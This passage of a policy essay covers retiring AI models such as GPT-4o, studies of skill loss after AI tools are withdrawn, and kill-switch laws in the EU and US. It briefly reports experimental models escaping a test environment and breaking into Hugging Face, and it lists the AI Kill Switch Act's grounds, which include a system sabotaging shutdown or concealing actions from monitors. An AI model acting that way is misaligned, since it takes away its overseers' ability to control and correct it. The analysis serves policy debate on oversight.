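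Some critics thought the protest showed that GPT-4o was harmful. Wu records that a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called the model "insufficiently aligned" in November 2025 and hoped it would die soon. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports the argument that the campaign was itself evidence of the problem, since the model had pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. This can happen without the model planning it. But people would also protest at losing a model that was good for them, so the protest alone can't show whether GPT-4o was harmful. The argument would also let a company treat every complaint about a withdrawal as a reason for the withdrawal.

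OpenAI had tried a narrower measure. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a conversation that turned sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This is close to the precise stop a safety engineer would want, because it leaves GPT-4o available for ordinary requests, such as a recipe. But it took GPT-4o away in the conversations that attached users valued most. About a fifth of the posts that made a demand in Wu's collection objected to such interventions.

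OpenAI's conduct makes it hard to tell how dangerous it thought GPT-4o was. In its retirement notice, the company cited low usage and better successors and didn't mention a safety defect. It also kept the model available to developers through the API. The last versions are due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), eleven months after ChatGPT users lost access. OpenAI could perhaps have argued that the risk was greatest in long private chats with vulnerable people, but developers can build companion apps too. If GPT-4o was merely old, OpenAI could reasonably have given its users more than two weeks' notice.

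### What notice can and can't do

A supplier has to be able to retire a faulty product without its customers' consent. Some of the people the product harms may be among those who most want to keep it, and others, such as a user's family, may not be customers. Running old models also takes money and computing power that could go to newer ones. The users had paid for a service, built habits or a business around it, and received a promise of plenty of notice, which supports a more modest claim than a right to keep GPT-4o forever.

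These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the right amount of notice depends on why the model is being retired. A model that is only out of date can stay available for months, but one that is hurting people may have to be shut down immediately. According to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a guide for developers, OpenAI has minimum notice periods for its API but can shorten them for safety or legal compliance. A company with such a rule should say which reason applies, or customers will suspect that it is citing safety for its own convenience.

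Retirements since then have mostly come with longer notice:

| Model | Announced | Withdrawn | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
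| Claude Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's API | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |

The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which promises at least 60 days' notice for every publicly released model on the API. Business customers have tended to get more time than individuals. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, business customers could still use it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot set up for a particular job, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

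Notice might also make protests less bitter. In Lai's study, 52% of the posts that described the change in words such as "forced" or "imposed" also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the others. But only 31 posts used such words, and people who already think in terms of rights may be more likely to call a change forced.

Attached users may become more attached during a long notice period. A supplier could close the model to new users immediately and give existing ones three months' notice, which would at least stop the number of users from growing. It could also try to prevent the attachment. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to its rules for model behaviour that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance. This conflicted with its effort at the time to make its newer models warmer to win over people who missed GPT-4o.

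Exporting conversations helps only a little. ChatGPT lets users download their chats, and OpenAI moved existing ones to newer models automatically, so a novelist keeps her drafts and notes but can't get new replies from GPT-4o. The API was little help either, because OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the version many fans preferred, on 17 February 2026. According to Wu, OpenAI never released a fixed copy of that version.

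Some campaigners now want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. 量子位 describes a proposal of 7 October 2026 by the user BlueBeba, which asks for the weights but not the training data or internal methods. If OpenAI published the weights, it would no longer have to run the model, but it would also lose the ability to withdraw it. That would be a serious loss if the allegations in the lawsuits are true.

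In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledges that retiring a model has downsides for users who value it, and it has published a trial support page for people moving between models. It also interviews each model before retirement, partly because it is unsure whether models have interests of their own. Keeping the weights is a middle course because Anthropic can bring a retired model back but still decides whether anyone can use it.

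Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot, and to developers on request, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company doesn't promise to do this for other models, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number it keeps running.

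## Studies of people who lose their AI tools

A lost skill is easier to overlook than grief for GPT-4o, because it shows only when the tool is off. Researchers have studied programmers, doctors and school students who had to work without AI, some for a few weeks and others for a single test.

To measure D, the harm from stopping, researchers need to compare people who have lost the tool with a record of their own work from before they had it, or with a similar group who never had it. Suppose a translator manages ten pages a day with AI and six after losing it. If she managed seven before she used AI, D is the one page a day she has lost since then, not the whole gap of four.

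### Programmers in Italy in 2023

On 1 April 2023, when ChatGPT was only about four months old, the Italian data protection authority blocked it over privacy concerns. The authority lifted the ban in late April.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 1,800 Italian programmers with 6,400 in Austria and France, using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that the Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

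The 50% figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds. It counts only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download, by users who had listed an employer or other organisation. Such a user had about a 2.4% chance of publishing a release on a given day, and the ban seemed to lower this by 1.2 percentage points. Given the margin of error, the true fall could have been anywhere from roughly 10% to 90%. Broader measures of activity didn't change significantly, and neither did releases by users who hadn't listed an organisation. Some users may also have written as much code as usual and only delayed releasing it.

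Many Italians looked for a way around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on a scale of 0 to 100. Over the week they averaged about 21 points higher. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entrances to a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about a tenth. These figures cover all Italian internet users, so they don't show how many programmers got back to ChatGPT. A VPN would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 everywhere.

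Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced these results in a new version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which analyzed over 36,000 users and also covered Spain. They found no significant overall effect on output, although Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", such as a bug report, on a given day. But less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT's wrong answers may have been wasting beginners' time, or ChatGPT may have distracted them. The paper counts anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced, which is a crude measure.

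*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, found that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week. So researchers disagree about whether the ban had any overall effect. None of these estimates measures D, because they compare programmers who had just lost ChatGPT with programmers who still had it.

The ban was also a narrow test, because Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and rival chatbots. At most it showed how much programmers depended on one product, at a time when they had hardly had a chance to forget any skills. The Italian results are now mostly of historical interest, because programmers hand over whole tasks to AI agents. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that a single agent, Claude Code, wrote about 4% of GitHub commits (saved changes to code).

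Service outages could provide a more up-to-date experiment. They come without warning, and people can't use a VPN to get round them. But most disrupt work for only a few hours, which is far too short to reveal much about skill. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used diaries to study knowledge workers who had to go without language models. Diaries can record what people postpone or do by hand, but researchers would still need to know how well those people worked before they had AI.

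### Doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

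Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The system then switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

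Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Unlike the Italian studies, this one makes the right comparison for D. If AI caused the whole fall, a clinic that switched it off would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 than if it had never bought the system.

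But the study was observational. It did not randomly assign doctors to use AI and had no comparison group of clinics without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

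Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. They couldn't adjust for the reason for the examination, which was missing for over a third of the patients, or for how long the doctors had spent looking, which wasn't recorded. The fall was also largest at the centre that had started with the highest rate, 39.7%. Because of regression to the mean, a centre with an unusually high rate in one quarter will tend to have a lower rate in the next, whether or not it introduces AI.

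Some of the results are consistent with AI being responsible. The rate fell at all four centres, even though the patients in the second period included more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas. But doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when working without AI. If so, they had lost a habit of attention, which they might recover quickly.

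Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) commented on the study in a letter with the same title. Budzyń and two co-authors wrote in reply to this and other letters that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors' performance without AI had declined.

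### A different result in Norway

A Norwegian trial tested what happens after doctors stop using the tool altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across. The Polish study used a different measure, so the figures below are best compared along each row.

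| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | On days without AI, between days with it | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not studied |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not studied | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not studied | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the withdrawal than before it started using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been a temporary effect of switching back and forth, which fades once the AI is permanently removed. If so, a clinic that stopped using AI would soon get its doctors' old performance back, which would strengthen the case for off switches.

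However, the trial can't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. They had also gained nothing measurable from the AI, and doctors who mostly ignore a tool would lose little when it is removed. The less experienced doctors were still learning throughout the trial, so ordinary progress could have hidden some harm. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

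Okumura and colleagues, whose study Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found that doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this result "a reassuring signal". But the study lasted three years, so improvement with experience could again have hidden a loss of skill. On present evidence, experienced doctors who still use AI on some days may do worse on days without it, and nobody has shown that the effect lasts.

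### Students who practised with GPT-4

A student who relies on AI too early may never learn the skill. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this in mathematics lessons in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Because the experiment was randomised, differences between its groups are much more likely to be due to the AI than those in the Polish study.

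One group practised with a plain GPT-4 assistant, which would simply answer their questions. Another had a tutoring version, which gave hints without handing over the solution. A control group practised without either. Everyone then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives these results, relative to the control group:

| Version | Practice problems solved correctly | Test without AI |
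|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% more | About the same |

The 17% is relative to the control group's score, so if that group averaged 60 marks, the students who had practised with the plain assistant averaged about 50. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, these students seem to have used the assistant as a "crutch" while practising. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that students who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning.

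The tutoring version is close to what a buyer who values an off switch should want. It helped students a great deal while it was on, and without it they did no worse than if they had never used it, so D was about zero. But their better practice results didn't lead to better test results, so a school can't use how well students work with AI to judge what they have learned.

The main weakness is that the experiment covered only a few lessons at a single school. It can't show whether the students caught up later, or whether years of practice with an assistant would do more damage. A student falling behind on one topic is also different from an adult forgetting how to do a job.

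### Developers who don't want to work without AI

METR ran into a different problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programming. In its first experiment, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second experiment that August with newer tools. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first experiment, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI on each task.

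This design works only if developers submit a fair sample of their work. In surveys, 30% to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Other developers declined to take part, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another compared doing too much work without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

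This is a selection effect, a distortion caused when the tasks or people missing from a study differ from those in it. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks. Fifty take two hours each with or without AI, and the other fifty take four hours each by hand and one hour with AI. All 100 tasks take 300 hours by hand and 150 with AI, a saving of 50%. If she keeps 40 of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the remaining 60 take 140 hours by hand and 110 with AI, so the measured saving is only about 21%.

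METR's raw results showed time savings of 18% for the developers from the first experiment and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals also include a slowdown of up to 9%. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, but described its data as "only very weak evidence" of how much. The problem is not limited to METR, because other randomised trials also depend on some programmers agreeing to work without AI. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of programmers' productivity, ten of which were randomised trials.

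METR's experiment didn't show that developers had lost any skill. Half of them had at least ten years' experience and could presumably still have done the tasks without AI. Lower pay also contributed to the refusals, since METR had cut its rate from $150 an hour to $50. A developer who refuses to work without AI for $50 an hour might agree for $150, in which case an employer could still stop using AI by paying more.

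Their reluctance may not be good evidence of AI's value, either. In METR's first experiment, developers believed AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down. People can therefore resist a shutdown that would do them little or no harm, and a manager who asks staff whether they could cope without a tool may get an overly pessimistic answer.

### What makes stopping more expensive over time

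Each time an AI system is switched off, most of the disruption is a one-time loss. Suppose a team loses two days to confusion when its system is switched off, and years of using the system have also made the team 10% slower at unaided work than it used to be. The team then loses one day in every ten to slowness. After 20 working days, it has lost as much time to slowness as to confusion, and the loss continues until the team relearns the work.

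Disruption can still grow as an organization connects more of its systems to an AI model, as the Pentagon did with Claude. But a short rehearsal exposes most of the disruption, so it's relatively easy to find and reduce. Lost skill is harder to deal with, because staff may not notice it while the tool is on and relearning can take months.

None of these studies lasted long enough to show how D changes over ten years. The most plausible reason for it to keep rising is staff turnover. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's doctors leave each year, and that their replacements have only ever worked with AI. If leavers are as likely to be new as old, the share who once worked without it falls to

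0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

after ten years. A refresher course may be enough for those 35%, but the other 65% would need to learn the skill from the beginning. On these assumptions D would rise even if no doctor ever forgot anything. The Turkish experiment is therefore at least as relevant to the long run as the Polish one, although schoolchildren learning algebra are a rough guide to trainee doctors.

Unwillingness to stop using AI raises D more indirectly. Employers may have to pay staff extra to work by hand, and the staff may be slow to comply. People who avoid working without AI also get less practice at it, so they can eventually lose the ability. Their reluctance also makes D harder to measure, because the people who depend most on AI are the least likely to volunteer for a study. METR expects this problem to get worse as AI improves.

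### Practice without the tool

Two letters about the Polish study proposed regular periods with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues suggested "AI-off practice" in routine work or simulations, and separate checks on how well staff perform with and without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov wanted such sessions for trainees, along with structured tests of competence. The ideas are sensible, but neither letter reported a trial of them.

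The Polish study gives some reason for doubt. After AI arrived, the doctors worked without it in 648 of 1,382 examinations, or 47%. Few employers would schedule that much practice, yet the detection rate in those examinations still fell. Perhaps AI wasn't the cause, or perhaps working without AI isn't enough by itself, because a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Simulations are more promising in this respect, since the trainer knows where the adenomas are and can point out the ones doctors miss. They also avoid withholding a useful tool from real patients.

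How people use AI may matter more than how many days they go without it. In the Turkish experiment, hints prevented nearly all the harm that ready answers caused. Budzyń and colleagues mention "cognitive forcing", which means making people think for themselves before they rely on the computer. For example, a radiology system could withhold its result until the doctor has recorded an opinion. This would slow the doctor down, so a hospital might require it for only one scan in ten.

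AI can also be part of good training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI performed better in their later colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally. The study compared only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

METR's experience suggests that a company should make its exercises short, compulsory and well paid, and should choose the tasks itself. If staff choose, they will probably save the hardest jobs for the following day, and the company will wrongly conclude that it can manage without AI.

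### When losing a skill does no harm

A common reply is that people lose skills because they no longer need them, and that hardly anyone can still use logarithm tables but nobody is worse off. Van de Sande and colleagues make a careful version of this argument. They call the change "skill reallocation", since doctors who spend less effort spotting polyps can give more attention to examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do next. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is missing, working poorly or giving misleading results.

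The average results can favour letting a skill decline. Suppose that doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients without AI and in 33% with it, but that using AI lowers their unaided rate to 22%. If the system is off for a fraction *f* of the time, the overall rate is

33 × (1 − *f*) + 22 × *f* = 33 − 11*f*,

which stays above 28 as long as *f* is below 5/11, or about 45%. A clinic whose AI worked on nine days out of ten would find more adenomas than before, despite its doctors' weaker skills.

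This depends on the tool doing better than people did before they had it. In Poland, the detection rate was 28.4% before AI arrived and 25.3% with it. The difference could be due to chance or the change in patients, but it doesn't suggest that the centres had lost an old skill and gained better results in return.

The reply also depends on the tool, or something equivalent, remaining available. People replaced logarithm tables with calculators, which many companies make and no supplier can switch off remotely. If a company uses a commercial AI model that its supplier or a government can cut off, it has more reason to keep people in practice, especially for work that can't wait while they relearn it.

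People may also need the skill to judge an AI's work while the AI is still running. A programmer can safely forget how to spell a command, because the computer will reject a misspelled one, but it's riskier to forget how to tell whether a program does what it should. If a company switches off a faulty agent, somebody will have to review the code it wrote and decide what to keep.

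## Stop buttons and kill switches in law, 2024 to 2026

Few laws require a company to keep people who could take over its AI's work. Legislators in Europe and the United States have focused on off switches instead, and they disagree about who should control them. The European Union's AI Act gives a stop button to the staff who use a system. Of the main American proposals, two leave the switch with the developer, and two would let officials order the developer to use it.

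### A stop button for users

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its stop-button requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and running power grids, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Article 14 obliges suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to reverse a system's output, decide not to use the system, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

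This suits the ordinary reasons for an off switch, because the person with the button needs no legal grounds to press it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Knight Capital had failed to do this for its router. If the organisation has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities.

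A supplier that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal keeps the system from reaching new customers, while a recall takes it out of service for existing customers. National authorities can order either, and the supplier then has at most 15 working days to comply. Under Article 82, they can also act against a system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. Except in urgent cases, the supplier gets at least ten working days to comment before the authority acts, and it can challenge the decision in court.

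None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but a few days before that, an amending law postponed them. According to The National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, the Act doesn't prevent a European employer from buying a screening tool that has no stop button.

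General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under separate rules, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a supplier restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a supplier that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can talk to the supplier before making a request, and the supplier can go to the EU's courts afterwards. This process might work for a model with a persistent defect, but the Act has no special procedure for stopping a general-purpose model within hours.

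### A switch that stays with the developer

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and every version derived from it, as far as the developer controlled them. Developers would also have had to write down in advance the conditions for a shutdown. Cloud companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model would have had to be able to cut the customer off.

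Under SB 1047, no official could order a shutdown directly, although the state's attorney general could sue. Before shutting a model down, the developer had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It didn't have to find out beforehand who would be affected, which would be difficult for a company that sees only its customers' accounts.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to how it selected models, rather than to the shutdown requirement. The bill selected them by size and cost, regardless of where people used them, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, requires safety plans and incident reports but no shutdown capability.

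John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, revived the idea nationally with his AI Emergency Button Act. He said it would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to give it a kill switch controlled by the company, not the government, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy rejected that proposal because another study could mean more delay.

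The bill had poor prospects even before Paul objected. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the Senate had no timetable for voting on the bill or on two other AI bills. Republican Tom Kean has also introduced kill-switch legislation in the House.

Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. In Europe the answer is roughly yes, since such software can count as a high-risk medical device. It is reasonable to require a way to stop software that might recommend the wrong dose. But Paul had a point about open-ended rules. A switch meant for a runaway model may be of little use in a prescription checker, whose users mainly need a way to keep prescribing safely without it.

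Leaving the switch with developers protects them from a hostile government, but it also gives the decision to those who may lose most from a shutdown. As in the earlier worked example, a company that bears only a small part of the damage from a defect may have no financial reason to stop, even when stopping would be better overall. A developer with millions of paying customers could easily be in that position.

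### A stop that officials can order

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the secretary of homeland security make this decision in emergencies. It applies only to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. To be covered, a system must also be offered to others and have earned its company at least $500 million in the previous year. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says few companies will reach that threshold.

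Those companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend the account of a single user who breaks the law or the terms of service, and shut the system down completely. A company would therefore need a way to suspend one customer for sending forged invoices, even though forged invoices would never justify an emergency order.

For such an order, the secretary must determine, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that at least one of these things has happened outside structured testing:

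- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It concealed a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The order must be proportionate, so it might only slow the model down or disable one ability. The company would carry it out, keep the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied.

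A company that disagrees with the order has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The order stays in force meanwhile. The company also has 60 days to seek review by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

A company that ignored an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. That would ruin a company with annual revenue of $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so the maximum fine would be about 15% of its daily revenue. It could pay the fine and keep running, at least until the attorney general persuaded a court to intervene. Europe's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion for the larger company, equal to 75 days of the maximum American fine.

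Some of the grounds are narrow and others are very broad. The jailbreak that led to Fable 5's shutdown in June would probably not have qualified, because nobody had died and the model had done what the researchers asked. But an agent that deletes a mailbox when its user asked it to tidy up might count as having pursued an unintended goal. The secretary could then issue an order, limited mainly by the requirement that it be "proportionate".

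It's also unclear whether the bill would cover the incident most often cited in its favour. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill doesn't seem to have been a knee-jerk reaction to this, a concern that Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports, because the sponsor's draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. A better criticism is that experimental models may fall outside the bill's definition, which is based on systems that a company offers to others and earns money from. The exemption for structured testing might also apply. Lieu could reply that OpenAI qualifies through its other models, and that a test is over once the models have escaped from it, but it would be better to settle both points in the bill's text.

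The U.S. House of Representatives received the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9917. Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants Congress to pass shutdown powers in the lame-duck session, the last weeks before newly elected members take their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, it lapses and someone will have to reintroduce it.

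### California's second attempt

Newsom returned to the idea two years after his veto, when he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. He sought advice on whether the state could feasibly require a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation repeatedly verifying that the switch worked. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order did not itself require anyone to install one.

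The resulting recommendations came out in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would require developers to have verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that this power is for cases where a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The danger would have to be an imminent catastrophe or a serious loss of human control.

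An order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order when the danger had passed, and investigate each case afterwards, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no comparable requirement to lift an order.

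Independent checks on the switch would be an improvement if auditors were free to report that it had failed. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. The recommendations suggest that officials might assign auditors, so that companies could no longer choose their own. The state has to set up the system first, and Newsom's order gives it until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming a verification organisation.

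California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign one.

| Text | Who must be able to stop the system | Who can order a stop | Grounds for an order | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The user's staff, with controls from the supplier | National authorities | A breach of the rules, or a risk to health, safety or rights | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
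| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No stop-button duty | European Commission | A breach of the rules, or a serious systemic risk | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| SB 1047 | Developers and large cloud companies | No official directly | None; developers set their own conditions | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers | No official, by Kennedy's account | None | Blocked from fast passage in September 2026 |
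| AI Kill Switch Act | The largest developers | Secretary of homeland security | One of four kinds of incident | Before the House |
| California recommendations | Developers of large models | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or serious loss of control | No bill yet |

### Who decides that there is an emergency

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it is still dangerously unclear who would use these switches, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act answers each question on paper. Its weakness is that the same secretary decides whether an incident has happened and hears the first appeal, and the president can dismiss the secretary at any time.

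The fear that a government might abuse such a power is reasonable, given Judge Lin's ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic. An official with a grudge could call a minor malfunction a loss of control and let the company lose customers while it appealed. The secretary would have to explain the order to Congress, and the company could challenge it in court. But the bill gives no right of appeal to anyone else, such as a hospital that depends on the model.

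Supporters can reply that the government already shut down Fable 5 under export rules not written for that purpose. A law with listed grounds and an appeal would be a better basis for such orders. But the AI Kill Switch Act would add a new power without restricting the old one, so an administration that couldn't show one of the four kinds of incident could try export controls again. To reduce the risk of abuse, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to order an AI service to stop, apart from ordinary court orders.

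Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that officials were "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. The bill's deadlines support him, since a company has 15 days to report an incident and the secretary might learn of it two weeks late, after the damage was done. California's recommendations would cut the deadline for critical incidents to 48 hours, which is still slow for an attack in progress. In most emergencies the developer will have to act first, and the power to give orders is a backup for when the developer can't or won't act.

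The duty to build a switch may therefore matter more than the power to order its use. In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, one supporter argued that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Another expected developers with good controls to win customers in high-stakes markets. If so, competition might produce the switches without a law. Some businesses are already writing similar terms into their contracts with AI suppliers, according to TechTarget. But those contracts protect the customer, and third parties, such as the people who receive a customer's forged invoices, have no part in negotiating them.

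Thierer also warns that companies might do only the minimum the law requires, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Knight Capital's reviews, which mostly confirmed that its existing controls worked, are an example. A rule that requires only a "technical capability" encourages the same minimal compliance. Surprise tests would be harder to pass with paperwork alone, especially if the inspector chose which account or server to stop.

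### A target for attackers

Any mechanism that can shut down an AI service could attract people who want to misuse it. How much a law adds to this risk depends on its design. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government no direct access to a company's servers (Anadolu Agency, *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*). The department would send an order, and the company's staff would carry it out, mostly with controls they already have, since any hosted service needs a way to suspend accounts.

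Hackers could instead forge an order. An employee who gets an urgent message at night and knows that delay may cost $20 million a day has a strong reason to obey before checking. Calling back on a number agreed beforehand would catch most forgeries and take only minutes. The company could also require two people to approve a complete shutdown while letting one person suspend a single account. A switch built into every chip would be a much more attractive target, because whoever stole the issuer's signing key might be able to disable computers worldwide.

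### More than one plug, and copies nobody can recall

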